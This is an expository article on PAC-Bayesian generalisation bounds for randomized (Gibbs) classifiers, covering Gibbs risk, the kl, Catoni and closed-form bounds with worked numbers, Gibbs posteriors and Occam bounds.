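# Generalisation bounds for randomized classifiers

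## What a randomized classifier is and how its risk is defined

A classifier is a rule that maps an input to a label, such as an e-mail to "spam" or "not spam". A randomized classifier consists of a collection of such rules and a probability for each. Each time it receives an input, it draws one rule according to these probabilities and outputs that rule's label. It is also called a stochastic classifier or a Gibbs classifier.

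Randomized classifiers are mostly of theoretical importance. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) observes that practitioners rarely use them directly for prediction. But one can prove an upper limit on their error rate on new inputs from the training data alone, and the limit is often close to the true rate. Such limits come from the theorems of PAC-Bayesian theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) traces to work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson in 1997 and by McAllester in 1998 and 1999. However, people usually want a guarantee for a deterministic rule, such as a neural network with fixed weights or a vote among the trees of a forest. So it matters how a randomized classifier compares with related deterministic rules, and how much of its guarantee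 carries over to them.

### The learning setting

A learner has a sample of n labelled examples (x, y), drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A hypothesis h is a fixed rule that maps an input to a label. Its 0-1 loss on an example is 1 if h(x) differs from y and 0 otherwise. The risk L(h) is the expected loss on a new example, which under the 0-1 loss is the probability of a mistake. The empirical risk L̂(h) is the fraction of mistakes on the sample. The learner can compute L̂(h) but not L(h), and the difference L(h) − L̂(h) is the generalization gap.

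For a hypothesis that the learner fixed before seeing any data, the gap is easy to control. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded independent quantities, gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.039. But learners choose their hypothesis after looking at the data. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each: with enough poor archers, one of them will probably get lucky and win the place. To remain valid after the choice, a guarantee has to hold for all candidates at once. For M candidates, the simplest version replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ), which raises the added term to about 0.070 when M is 1,000. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes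 bounds*, attributes the extra ln M to having to learn which of the M predictors is best. This version gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many candidates.

### Distributions in place of a single choice

In PAC-Bayesian theory, the learner chooses a probability distribution over hypotheses instead of a single hypothesis. The prior π is any distribution that does not depend on the data used in the bound, and the posterior ρ is any distribution the learner chooses after seeing the data. These terms come from Bayesian statistics and are slightly misleading, because the prior need not represent anyone's beliefs and the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. A guarantee still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it is weak.

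How far the learner has moved from π to ρ is measurable, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(ρ‖π) = E_{h∼ρ} [ ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ) ],

where E_{h∼ρ} denotes the average over hypotheses drawn from ρ. (Lower-case kl(p‖q) denotes the same quantity for two coins with biases p and q.) Take 1,000 hypotheses and a uniform prior. A posterior that puts all its weight on one hypothesis has divergence ln 1,000, about 6.9. A posterior that spreads its weight evenly over 100 of them has divergence ln 10, about 2.3. PAC-Bayes bounds grow with this number, so they reward a learner for not choosing more finely than the data warrant. If two classifiers make equally many mistakes on the sample, as Seldin points out, there is no reason to select between them. When the prior is continuous, as with the weights of a neural network, a posterior concentrated on a single point has infinite divergence,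 and this is the technical reason why the theory deals in randomized rules to begin with.

A posterior ρ defines two predictors. The randomized classifier draws a new h from ρ for every input x and outputs h(x). In Seldin's definition, the draw comes before the classifier observes x, which makes clear that h cannot depend on x. The majority vote weights every hypothesis's prediction for x by ρ and outputs the label with the largest total weight, without drawing a hypothesis. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) allows any rule for breaking ties, while *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) treats a tie as an abstention and counts it as an error.

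### The Gibbs risk

The risk of the randomized classifier, or Gibbs risk, is the probability that it mislabels a new example. Two sources of chance enter, the example and the draw of h, and they are independent, so the order of averaging does not matter:

Gibbs risk = E_{(x,y)} E_{h∼ρ} 1[h(x) ≠ y] = E_{h∼ρ} E_{(x,y)} 1[h(x) ≠ y] = E_{h∼ρ} [ L(h) ].

Here 1[·] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The Gibbs risk is thus the ρ-average of the individual risks. Likewise, the empirical Gibbs risk is the ρ-average of L̂(h), which the learner can compute, or at least estimate by sampling from ρ.

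The Gibbs risk is a weighted average of the hypotheses' error rates, so it does not depend on which inputs they get wrong. In an example from Masegosa and colleagues, three equally weighted hypotheses each err on a third of the inputs, which gives a Gibbs risk of 1/3. If their errors do not overlap, two of the three are right on every input, and the majority vote never errs. If the three hypotheses are identical, the vote errs on a third of the inputs.

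Let W(x, y) be the ρ-weight of the hypotheses that are wrong on the example (x, y). The Gibbs risk is the mean of W. The vote can err only where W is at least one half, so its risk depends on how W is distributed across examples, which the mean alone does not determine. The tandem loss captures shared errors by considering two hypotheses at a time. It is the probability that two independent draws from ρ both err on the same example, which equals the mean of W². In the example, it is 1/9 with separate error regions and 1/3 with identical hypotheses. The disagreement is the probability that two independent draws from ρ give different labels to the same input. It does not depend on the true label, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it.

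The Gibbs risk is easier to bound than the risk of the majority vote because it is an average of the individual classifiers' risks. Most PAC-Bayesian guarantees for the vote therefore bound the Gibbs risk first, and in the standard version the resulting bound on the vote's risk is twice the bound on the Gibbs risk.

### A fresh draw for each input, or one draw for good

Another way to use ρ is to draw one hypothesis and keep it. Bastian and colleagues describe a practical procedure that learns the posterior, samples a single model and deploys it. Averaged over the draw, the model's error rate equals the Gibbs risk, but the two schemes behave very differently in use.

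If two hypotheses have equal weight and risks of 0 and 0.2, the Gibbs risk is 0.1. Over 1,000 new inputs, this means 100 errors on average, whether a hypothesis is drawn afresh for each input or drawn once and used for all of them. With fresh draws, each input has an independent 10% chance of error, so the number of errors has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), about 9.5, and a total below 70 or above 130 is unlikely. With a single draw, there are no errors half the time and about 200 the other half. The standard deviation is then about 100, and totals near the average of 100 almost never occur.

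If G is the Gibbs risk and N is the number of new inputs, the variance of the error count with fresh draws is N·G(1 − G). Using a single draw for all N inputs adds N(N − 1) times the variance of L(h) under ρ. This second term grows with the square of N, so a longer run does not average it out. It vanishes only if all the hypotheses that ρ can produce have the same risk. When the posterior is concentrated on hypotheses of nearly equal risk, the choice between the schemes hardly affects the error count.

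The distinction also matters for guarantees. Hellström and colleagues separate bounds on the average over the posterior from "single-draw" bounds, which hold with high probability over the sample and the draw together and which other authors call disintegrated. In the example, a limit of 0.1 on the Gibbs risk is correct, but a user who draws once has an even chance of getting a classifier whose risk is twice that. Alquier lists three separate risks that a bound can target: the risk of one random draw, the average risk over draws and the risk of the aggregated predictor. He also uses "randomized estimator" for the procedure that draws one parameter from the posterior, so readers have to check which scheme an author means.

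A classifier that makes a fresh draw for each input can give different answers when it meets the same input twice. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, give the example of a spam filter that rejects spam 99% of the time. If each copy of a message has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a spammer who sends 300 copies has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient needs one reproducible answer. Drawing a single classifier and using it for every input removes this inconsistency, but they note that the resulting model "remains random", because someone who repeated the procedure on the same data could deploy a different classifier.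 Derandomization means turning a guarantee about the randomized rule into one about a deterministic predictor.

### Some member of the mixture is at least as good

The Gibbs risk is linear in ρ. If ρ is a mixture of 30% of one posterior and 70% of another, its Gibbs risk is 30% of the first posterior's Gibbs risk plus 70% of the second's. The Gibbs risk is also an average of the risks of the hypotheses in the support of ρ (the set of hypotheses it can produce), so at least one of them has a risk no higher than the Gibbs risk. Randomizing therefore never gives a lower risk than always using the best hypothesis in the mixture. In the example with risks 0 and 0.2, anyone who knew the two risks would use the hypothesis with risk 0.

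The learner does not know the hypotheses' true risks, only their empirical risks, which are noisy. If two hypotheses have true risks of 10% and 11% and make their errors independently, the worse one will make fewer mistakes on a sample of 1,000 examples more than one time in five. Linearity of the risk therefore implies that a good deterministic rule exists but gives no way to find it, and a guarantee for the mixture does not automatically hold for the member with the lowest empirical risk.

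The empirical Gibbs risk is also linear in the posterior, so no posterior can have a lower training error than the best single hypothesis on the sample. A learner that only minimized training error would therefore have no reason to randomize. In PAC-Bayes bounds, the reason to spread weight over several hypotheses is the divergence term.

### Where randomized rules come from, and two confusing names

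The oldest source of randomized classifiers is Bayesian sampling. In 1991 Haussler, Kearns and colleagues compared two ways of predicting from a Bayesian posterior. Their "Bayes algorithm" makes the optimal prediction, but the resulting rule may lie outside the hypothesis class. Their "Gibbs algorithm" draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and predicts with it, so the rule it uses is always in the class.

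Adding noise to the weights of a neural network also produces a randomized classifier. Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, measured how sensitive a network was to noise in each parameter and used the result to build a distribution over networks. Ensembles provide a distribution with little extra work. A random forest is a finite set of decision trees, and *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (2018) defines its Gibbs classifier as the rule that draws a tree for each input. Randomized classifiers also arise outside the study of generalization. Cotter and colleagues note that training under constraints, such as a requirement to treat groups equally, often produces a stochastic classifier, because the methods with theoretical guarantees for such problems output one.

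In most of statistics, the "Bayes classifier" outputs the most probable label under the true distribution, and no classifier has a lower risk. Many PAC-Bayes papers, including those by Germain and colleagues, use the name for the ρ-weighted majority vote and call its risk the "Bayes risk", which can be well above the lowest achievable risk. The two meanings coincide if the share of the ρ-weighted vote for each label matches that label's true probability, but the theory doesn't require this.

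The term "Gibbs posterior" can also cause confusion, because "Gibbs" there refers to exponential weights, whereas in "Gibbs classifier" it refers to the random draw. A Gibbs classifier can therefore use any posterior, and the Gibbs posterior can also be used in a majority vote. The Gibbs posterior has weights proportional to π(h)·exp(−λL̂(h)). At λ = 0 it equals the prior, and as λ grows it concentrates on the hypotheses with the fewest training mistakes. It matters because it minimises certain PAC-Bayes bounds, as *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023) explains. *Linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation* (2010) contrasts its own randomized algorithm with the "classical Gibbs estimator", meaning the one with exponential weights.

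### Three senses of "as well as"

Whether a randomized classifier generalises as well as a deterministic one is really three questions, and the answers can differ.

In the strict sense, "generalization" means a small gap between training error and true error. A useless classifier can generalize in this sense. For example, a rule that guesses between two labels with a fair coin has a training error and a true error of about one half each, so there is hardly any gap.

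It may have an equally small true error. That is what a user cares about, and no one can observe it directly.

A risk certificate is the upper bound on risk that a theorem gives for a trained predictor. It is vacuous if it is no better than a trivial bound. A low certificate means that the true error is low, unless the sample was one of the misleading ones, which occur with probability at most δ. A high certificate may mean only that the available proof is weak. Alquier gives the example of a certificate of 0.12 at 99% confidence and adds that the user cannot tell from it whether a larger sample could improve on 0.12.

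The pair of hypotheses with true risks of 10% and 11% shows that the senses can differ. Suppose the learner fixes both hypotheses in advance, has 1,000 training examples, and considers two policies. The first mixes the hypotheses half and half regardless of the data, and the second picks the one with fewer training mistakes. A normal approximation, assuming independent errors, gives the following averages. The bounds use Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05, and the bound for the second policy covers both hypotheses.

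| Policy | Training error | True error | Gap | Provable bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix half and half | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0 | 14.4% |
| Pick the better record | 9.8% | 10.2% | 0.4 points | 14.1% |

Mixing gives a smaller gap between training and true error, but picking gives a lower true error and a very slightly lower bound. The gap from picking widens with more candidates. Among 1,000 hypotheses with independent errors and a true risk of 10% each, the lowest training error would be about 7%, a gap of roughly three points, while the true error would be 10% under either policy.

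Published comparisons often concern only one of the senses. Langford and Caruana report bounds for their noisy networks that are orders of magnitude tighter than the best bounds for deterministic networks. This result compares what can be proved about the networks and doesn't establish which kind makes fewer mistakes.

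## Proofs that bound the risk of the randomized rule

PAC-Bayesian theory grew out of an attempt to give Bayesian-style learners a guarantee that holds even when their prior is wrong. After Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's "A PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator", McAllester proved the first theorems called PAC-Bayesian in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998). The journal version (1999) explains that a designer can put knowledge about the likely setting into the prior, and the guarantee still holds for every distribution that might generate the independent examples. In 2001 Langford and Seeger gave the theorem the form that most later work uses, in which a kl divergence compares the training risk with the true risk. With Megiddo, they used a related bound in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers* to justify methods that average many predictions, such as Bayesian classification.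 Maurer then sharpened the constants in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004).

### The theorem

Fix a prior π before looking at the sample, and write E_ρ for the average over hypotheses drawn from ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples, every posterior ρ satisfies

kl( E_ρ[L̂(h)] ‖ E_ρ[L(h)] ) ≤ [ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

The left side compares the empirical Gibbs risk with the Gibbs risk by means of the divergence between two coins,

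kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

This divergence is zero when p = q and grows as q moves away from p. It suits error rates because a coin with bias q lands heads in a fraction p of n tosses with probability at most e^(−n·kl(p‖q)). A large value therefore means the observed training error would be very unlikely if the true risk were q.

On the right side, KL(ρ‖π) is the penalty for choosing ρ after seeing the data, and ln(1/δ) is the penalty for requiring confidence 1 − δ. The remaining ln(2√n) is a by-product of the proof. Below, K stands for the whole right side.

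### The proof

Let f(h) = n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)), which is large when the empirical risk L̂(h) is far from the true risk L(h). We can't compute f because it depends on the true risk, but the proof uses only its typical size. The argument below follows Seldin.

*Change of measure.* The difficulty is that ρ depends on the sample. The following inequality replaces an average over ρ with an average over π, which does not:

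E_ρ[f(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[ e^f(h) ].

The proof uses the fact that f(h) is the sum of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) and ln(e^(f(h))·π(h)/ρ(h)). The average of the first term over ρ is KL(ρ‖π). By Jensen's inequality, the average of the second term over ρ is at most the logarithm of the average of e^(f(h))·π(h)/ρ(h) over ρ. The factor ρ cancels, which leaves the logarithm of the average of e^(f(h)) over π. This step is deterministic and holds for any sample, any f and any pair of distributions.

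*The exponential moment of one fixed hypothesis.* How large is e^f(h) on average over samples? If h has true risk p, its number of mistakes k follows a binomial distribution, so

E[ e^f(h) ] = Σ_k Pr(k mistakes) · e^(n·kl(k/n‖p)), with k running from 0 to n.

The probability of k mistakes is at most e^(−n·kl(k/n‖p)), which cancels the exponential, so each of the n + 1 terms is at most 1 and the sum is at most n + 1. Maurer tightened this bound to 2√n by estimating the terms with Stirling's formula for factorials. For n = 10,000, the first bound is 10,001 and Maurer's is 200, which simplifies a more detailed estimate of about 127.

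The risk p cancels out of the sum, so the expectation is the same for every hypothesis whose risk is strictly between 0 and 1. Maurer also showed that the expectation is at least √n, so this step of the proof can't be improved much. The upper bound extends to any loss between 0 and 1, because replacing such a loss with a random loss of 0 or 1 that has the same mean can only increase the expectation.

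*Markov's inequality.* Let M = E_π[ e^f(h) ], the prior average of this quantity on the observed sample. Since π does not depend on the sample, the averages over h and over samples can be taken in either order, so the expectation of M is also at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, so M is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

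*Jensen's inequality for kl.* On that event, the change of measure gives

E_ρ[ n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) ] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ).

The left side is an average of divergences. Because kl is convex, this average is at least as large as the divergence between the two averages, which the theorem bounds. Dividing by n completes the proof.

### Why one event covers every posterior

The proof uses probability only to bound M, which does not depend on ρ. Whenever M is below its threshold, the risk bound holds for all posteriors at once. A learner can therefore compute the bound for a thousand posteriors and keep the one with the lowest bound, or search for the best posterior by gradient descent, without changing δ. The bound also covers the posterior given by Bayes' rule, though that posterior usually does not have the lowest bound.

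The union bound instead gives every hypothesis its own share of δ, which is impossible when there are uncountably many. Classical bounds get around this with the VC dimension, a measure of how many ways a class of hypotheses can label a sample. Seldin compares these bounds to a buffet that charges a fixed price on entry, and PAC-Bayes to one that charges customers on leaving for what they took. The charge on leaving corresponds to KL, which is zero if the learner keeps ρ = π. The guarantee is then nearly the one for a single hypothesis fixed in advance.

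The PAC-Bayesian bound contains a ln(2√n) term that can be avoided for a single hypothesis, where a direct argument gives kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. Seldin notes that this argument does not combine with the PAC-Bayesian proof. Maurer considered Markov's inequality the loosest step in that proof and thought that removing the term, if possible at all, would take a completely different approach. Other bounds shrink or remove the term but multiply KL by a constant above one. This makes them looser overall when KL grows faster than ln n, which Maurer regarded as the usual case in machine learning.

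The earlier version of the theorem had ln(2n) in the numerator and n − 1 in the denominator. Maurer called the improvement to the bound "not spectacular", but it greatly increases confidence. With 10,000 examples, a limit that the old version gave with failure probability 1/100 now has failure probability below 1/10,000.

### From the theorem to a number

The theorem bounds the Gibbs risk only implicitly, because the risk appears inside the kl divergence. The numerical bound is the largest q with kl(E_ρ[L̂]‖q) ≤ K. This inverse has no closed form, but kl increases as q rises above the empirical risk, so bisection finds it quickly.

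If n = 10,000, the empirical Gibbs risk is 0.05, KL(ρ‖π) = 200 and δ = 0.05, then ln(2√n/δ) = ln 4,000, which is about 8.3, and K is 208.3/10,000, or about 0.0208. The exact inverse gives an upper limit of about 0.107. The theorem also gives a lower limit on the Gibbs risk, here about 0.017, which holds on the same event and so doesn't reduce the confidence. KL accounts for 200 of the 208.3 in the numerator, so neither the confidence level nor the ln(2√n) term has much effect.

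Explicit formulas are weaker than the exact inverse but easier to read and to optimize. Each comes from a simpler function that lies below kl. The best known is Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(q − p)², which leads to

E_ρ[L] ≤ E_ρ[L̂] + √(K/2).

This is McAllester's bound with better constants. In the example it gives 0.152, which exceeds the training error by almost twice as much as the exact inverse does.

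Pinsker's inequality is loose for small error rates because it ignores the fact that a coin with a small bias varies less than a fair one. A refinement for q > p takes this into account: kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q). Solving it for the Gibbs risk gives the "PAC-Bayes-quadratic" bound,

E_ρ[L] ≤ ( √(E_ρ[L̂] + K/2) + √(K/2) )²,

which is 0.121 in the example. It beats the Pinsker form exactly when its value is below 1/4. Tolstikhin and Seldin used a simpler expression, E_ρ[L̂] + √(2·E_ρ[L̂]·K) + 2K, which gives 0.137.

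García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*, improved both formulas. Their "refined Tolstikhin–Seldin" (RTS) bound halves the last term:

E_ρ[L] ≤ E_ρ[L̂] + √(2·E_ρ[L̂]·K) + K.

The RTS bound follows from the inequality kl(p‖q) ≥ q − √(2pq − p²). Both sides are zero at q = p, and the left side grows at least as fast as the right as q increases, so the inequality holds for all q ≥ p. The "tighter refined Pinsker" (TRP) bound adds a factor 1 − p to the denominator of the refined Pinsker inequality, which is the same as replacing K with K(1 − E_ρ[L̂]) in the quadratic bound. In the example, RTS gives 0.116 and TRP gives 0.118.

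The ranking of the formulas depends on the training error. The following values use the same K with three different empirical Gibbs risks.

| Form of the bound | Empirical risk 0 | Empirical risk 0.05 | Empirical risk 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 0.102 | 0.152 | 0.502 |
| Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.042 | 0.137 | 0.571 |
| PAC-Bayes-quadratic | 0.042 | 0.121 | 0.552 |
| TRP | 0.042 | 0.118 | 0.513 |
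| RTS | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.550 |
| Exact inverse | 0.021 | 0.107 | 0.502 |

At a training error of 0.40 the old Pinsker form is almost exact, and RTS is clearly worse. García-Pérez and colleagues found that three of the closed forms are enough to cover the whole range: RTS when the empirical risk and K are small, TRP when the empirical risk is large, and Pinsker for most of the rest. The exact inverse is never worse than these forms and takes almost no time to compute, so there is no reason to use them for a reported certificate. They are more useful in training, where an algorithm has to differentiate the bound, but García-Pérez and colleagues also derive the gradient of the exact inverse by implicit differentiation, so the closed forms can be avoided there too.

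### Slow and fast rates

In the RTS formula, the term K shrinks roughly like 1/n if KL stays fixed, while √(2·E_ρ[L̂]·K) shrinks only like 1/√n. When the training error is clearly positive, the square root dominates for large n, which gives the slow rate. When the training error is zero, the square root vanishes and only K remains, which gives the fast rate.

If the sample grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000 while KL stays at 200, the exact bound at zero training error falls from about 0.021 to 0.0002, a factor of nearly 100. At a training error of 0.05, the margin between the bound and the training error falls from 0.057 to about 0.005, a factor of about 12. The Pinsker margin falls from 0.102 to 0.010 at both training errors, because its formula does not depend on the training error.

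Seldin points out that the fast rate comes from the kl divergence rather than from randomization. The same divergence also gives fast rates in bounds for single hypotheses. Assuming a constant KL is also optimistic, because a learner usually moves further from its prior as it gets more data.

### Catoni's bound and PAC-Bayes-λ

The proof uses only two properties of kl, its convexity and its small exponential moment. *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2009) therefore states the theorem for any convex function D of the empirical and true risks. The numerator then contains the logarithm of the average of e^(nD) over samples and over the prior. Setting D to twice the squared difference between the two risks gives McAllester's bound, and setting D to kl gives the theorem above.

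A third choice makes D linear in the empirical risk. For a constant C > 0, let

D(L̂, L) = −ln( 1 − L·(1 − e^(−C)) ) − C·L̂.

For a fixed hypothesis, the number of mistakes nL̂(h) is binomial, so the average of e^(−C·n·L̂(h)) is exactly (1 − L(h)·(1 − e^(−C)))^n. The other part of D contributes the inverse of this factor. The exponential moment is thus exactly 1, and the ln(2√n) term disappears. Solving for the Gibbs risk gives a bound due to Catoni:

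E_ρ[L] ≤ { 1 − exp( −C·E_ρ[L̂] − [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/n ) } / (1 − e^(−C)).

The user has to choose C before seeing the data, which is a drawback because a poor choice loosens the bound. In the running example, C = 1 gives 0.107, about as good as the exact kl inverse, but C = 0.1 gives 0.263 and C = 5 gives 0.238. The best value of C, about 0.81, gives 0.106, slightly better than the kl theorem, but the user could not have known that value in advance.

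Germain and colleagues show that, for any pair of risks, the largest value of D over all C is exactly kl(L̂‖L). The kl theorem therefore matches Catoni's bound with the best C in hindsight, apart from the ln(2√n) term. One can also fix a grid of parameter values and divide δ among them. According to Alquier, this adds a term of order ln n for an evenly spaced grid and ln ln n for a geometric one. The geometric grid is better for very large samples, but he warns that smaller constants can favour McAllester's form when the sample is small, and small samples matter for real certificates.

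Experiments favour the kl form over older alternatives. In the classification experiments of *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (2019), exact inversion of the kl bound gave a tighter result on every dataset than both a version of Catoni's bound and a variance-based bound by Tolstikhin and Seldin. The paper's own bound can be tighter still on large samples, where its leading term does not involve KL and is close to the training error.

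A bound with a free parameter is useful for optimization, and one can have it without fixing the parameter in advance. The PAC-Bayes-λ inequality starts from the refined Pinsker form of the theorem,

E_ρ[L] − E_ρ[L̂] ≤ √(2·E_ρ[L]·K).

Since the Gibbs risk appears on both sides, the next step replaces the square root with a sum. For every t > 0, the root is at most (t/2)·E_ρ[L] + K/t. (Seldin calls the parameter λ. The letter t keeps it apart from the λ in the Gibbs posterior.) Collecting the terms with E_ρ[L] on the left gives, for t between 0 and 2,

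E_ρ[L] ≤ E_ρ[L̂]/(1 − t/2) + K/( t·(1 − t/2) ).

This bound holds simultaneously for all ρ and all t because it follows from the kl theorem by algebra alone. In the example, the best t is about 0.59, which gives a bound of 0.121. This equals the quadratic bound because both use the same refined Pinsker inequality and using the best t does not loosen the bound.

### The Gibbs posterior minimises the bound

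Which posterior gives the lowest certificate? In Catoni's bound with C fixed, ρ appears only through C·E_ρ[L̂] + KL(ρ‖π)/n, and the bound increases with this quantity. Multiply it by n and write λ = Cn. The learner then has to minimise

λ·E_ρ[L̂] + KL(ρ‖π).

The first term favours hypotheses with few training mistakes and the second favours staying near the prior. Let ρ_λ be the Gibbs posterior, with density ρ_λ(h) = π(h)·e^(−λL̂(h))/Z, where Z = E_π[e^(−λL̂(h))] makes the weights sum to one. Substituting this density into the definition of the divergence gives

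λ·E_ρ[L̂] + KL(ρ‖π) = KL(ρ‖ρ_λ) − ln Z.

The term ln Z does not depend on ρ. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the unique minimiser is ρ = ρ_λ. Germain and colleagues reach the same result with Lagrange multipliers. The identity also gives the change-of-measure inequality from the proof with f = −λL̂, which becomes an equality exactly when ρ is the Gibbs posterior.

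In the Gibbs posterior, each additional training mistake multiplies a hypothesis's weight by e^(−C), which is about 0.44 when C = 0.81. If two hypotheses have equal prior weight and make 100 and 110 mistakes, the better one is about 22,000 times as likely as the other at C = 1, but only about 2.7 times as likely at C = 0.1. The amount of randomization in the optimal rule depends on C and on how clearly the data separate the hypotheses.

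At the minimum, the bound depends on the data only through Z. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) uses this to judge whether it could help to have features that are available during training but not when the classifier is used, such as a biopsy result for a system that will receive only images. It compares ln Z with and without these features, which requires averages over the prior but no trained posterior. A larger ln Z means a lower minimum bound, but does not by itself imply a lower true risk.

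For the PAC-Bayes-λ bound with t fixed, the minimiser is again a Gibbs posterior, now with λ = tn. Given ρ, there is also a formula for the best t:

t = 2 / ( √(2·E_ρ[L̂]/K + 1) + 1 ).

Seldin describes an algorithm that alternates between the two updates. Each update lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged, so the algorithm converges. It does not always reach the global minimum, because the bound is not jointly convex in ρ and t.

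Z is intractable to compute for most infinite classes. One solution is to build a finite class. The learner trains m hypotheses, each on r of the n examples, and tests each on the other n − r examples. The theorem then applies to the validation errors, with n − r in place of n and typically a uniform prior over the m hypotheses. Z is then a sum of m terms.

Another solution is to restrict ρ to a convenient family. Germain and colleagues use Gaussian distributions with unit variance for both the prior and the posterior over the weights of a linear classifier. If the centres are w₀ and w, the divergence is ½‖w − w₀‖². With w₀ = 0, minimising Catoni's bound is very similar to training a support vector machine, a standard linear method that balances a penalty for margin violations against ½‖w‖². The difference is that the Gibbs risk gives a smooth, non-convex penalty instead of the support vector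 machine's convex one.

In their experiments, minimising the kl bound directly, with a prior centred at zero, gave clearly worse classifiers than minimising the Catoni objective with C chosen by cross-validation, which was competitive with support vector machines. Seldin likewise reports that choosing the trade-off by cross-validation usually works better than choosing it with the bound. The posterior with the lowest bound therefore does not necessarily have the lowest true risk.

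### Point masses and the Occam bound

The theorem does not require ρ to be spread out. A learner could put all its weight on one hypothesis h, which makes the "randomized" classifier deterministic. Whether the guarantee survives depends on the prior. For a countable class, the divergence separates into two parts:

KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ[ ln(1/π(h)) ] − H(ρ),

where H(ρ) = E_ρ[ ln(1/ρ(h)) ] is the entropy of the posterior, a measure of how widely it spreads its weight. A point mass has zero entropy and costs ln(1/π(h)). The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem then reads

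kl( L̂(h) ‖ L(h) ) ≤ [ ln(1/π(h)) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n for every h at once.

This is an Occam bound, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations, because the designer usually gives simple hypotheses more prior weight. A direct proof is even shorter. Give hypothesis h the share π(h)·δ of the failure probability, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each, and add up the failures. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

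L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(1/(π(h)δ)) / 2n ).

Seldin applies this to binary decision trees. There are 2^(2^d) trees of depth d, and each gets the prior weight 2^(−(d+1))·2^(−2^d). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.024 for a tree of depth 3 and 0.19 for a tree of depth 10. Randomization is therefore optional in a countable class, but spreading ρ evenly over k hypotheses with equal training error and equal prior weight lowers the divergence by ln k.

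With a continuous prior the cost of a point mass is infinite, and a one-dimensional case shows how it builds up. Let the prior be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the posterior have the same mean and standard deviation σ. The divergence is

KL = ln(1/σ) − (1 − σ²)/2,

which is 1.8 for σ = 0.1, 4.1 for σ = 0.01 and 6.4 for σ = 0.001. Each further decimal place of precision costs about ln 10, or 2.3. For independent weights the costs add up, so 1,000 weights cost about 1,800, 4,100 and 6,400 at the three noise levels. If n = 10,000 and the empirical Gibbs risk is 0.05, the exact bounds are about 0.28, 0.45 and 0.57. The last is worse than guessing between two labels, even though the centre of the posterior has not moved from that of the prior.

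For continuous classes, the theorem therefore gives a useful bound only if the weights have enough noise and the noisy classifiers still fit the training data. The bound's complexity penalty depends largely on the precision the task requires, multiplied by the number of weights. García-Pérez and colleagues consider this growth with the number of parameters the main problem of PAC-Bayes for neural networks. If the posterior has the same noise as the prior, precision adds nothing to the penalty, which then comes only from the distance between the centres, as in the linear classifiers above. A guarantee for a single set of weights drawn from ρ requires a different kind of theorem, a disintegrated bound.

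### Assumptions and how to relax them

The proof uses three assumptions. The prior must not depend on the sample, because the proof swaps the averages over hypotheses and samples before applying Markov's inequality. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, and the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, because the bound on the exponential moment relies on both conditions. The proof does not assume that the class contains a good hypothesis or that the data follow a particular distribution.

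Within these limits, the kl theorem is tightest for the 0-1 loss. It can be loose for losses with intermediate values, because the proof replaces each loss with a 0-1 variable of the same mean, which has the largest possible variance for that mean. In an extreme example from Seldin, every loss equals one half, so the average always equals its mean, yet the kl inequality still leaves a margin of order 1/√n. The "split-kl" inequality of Wu and colleagues reduces this looseness by writing a loss with several values as a weighted sum of 0-1 variables and applying the kl inequality to each.

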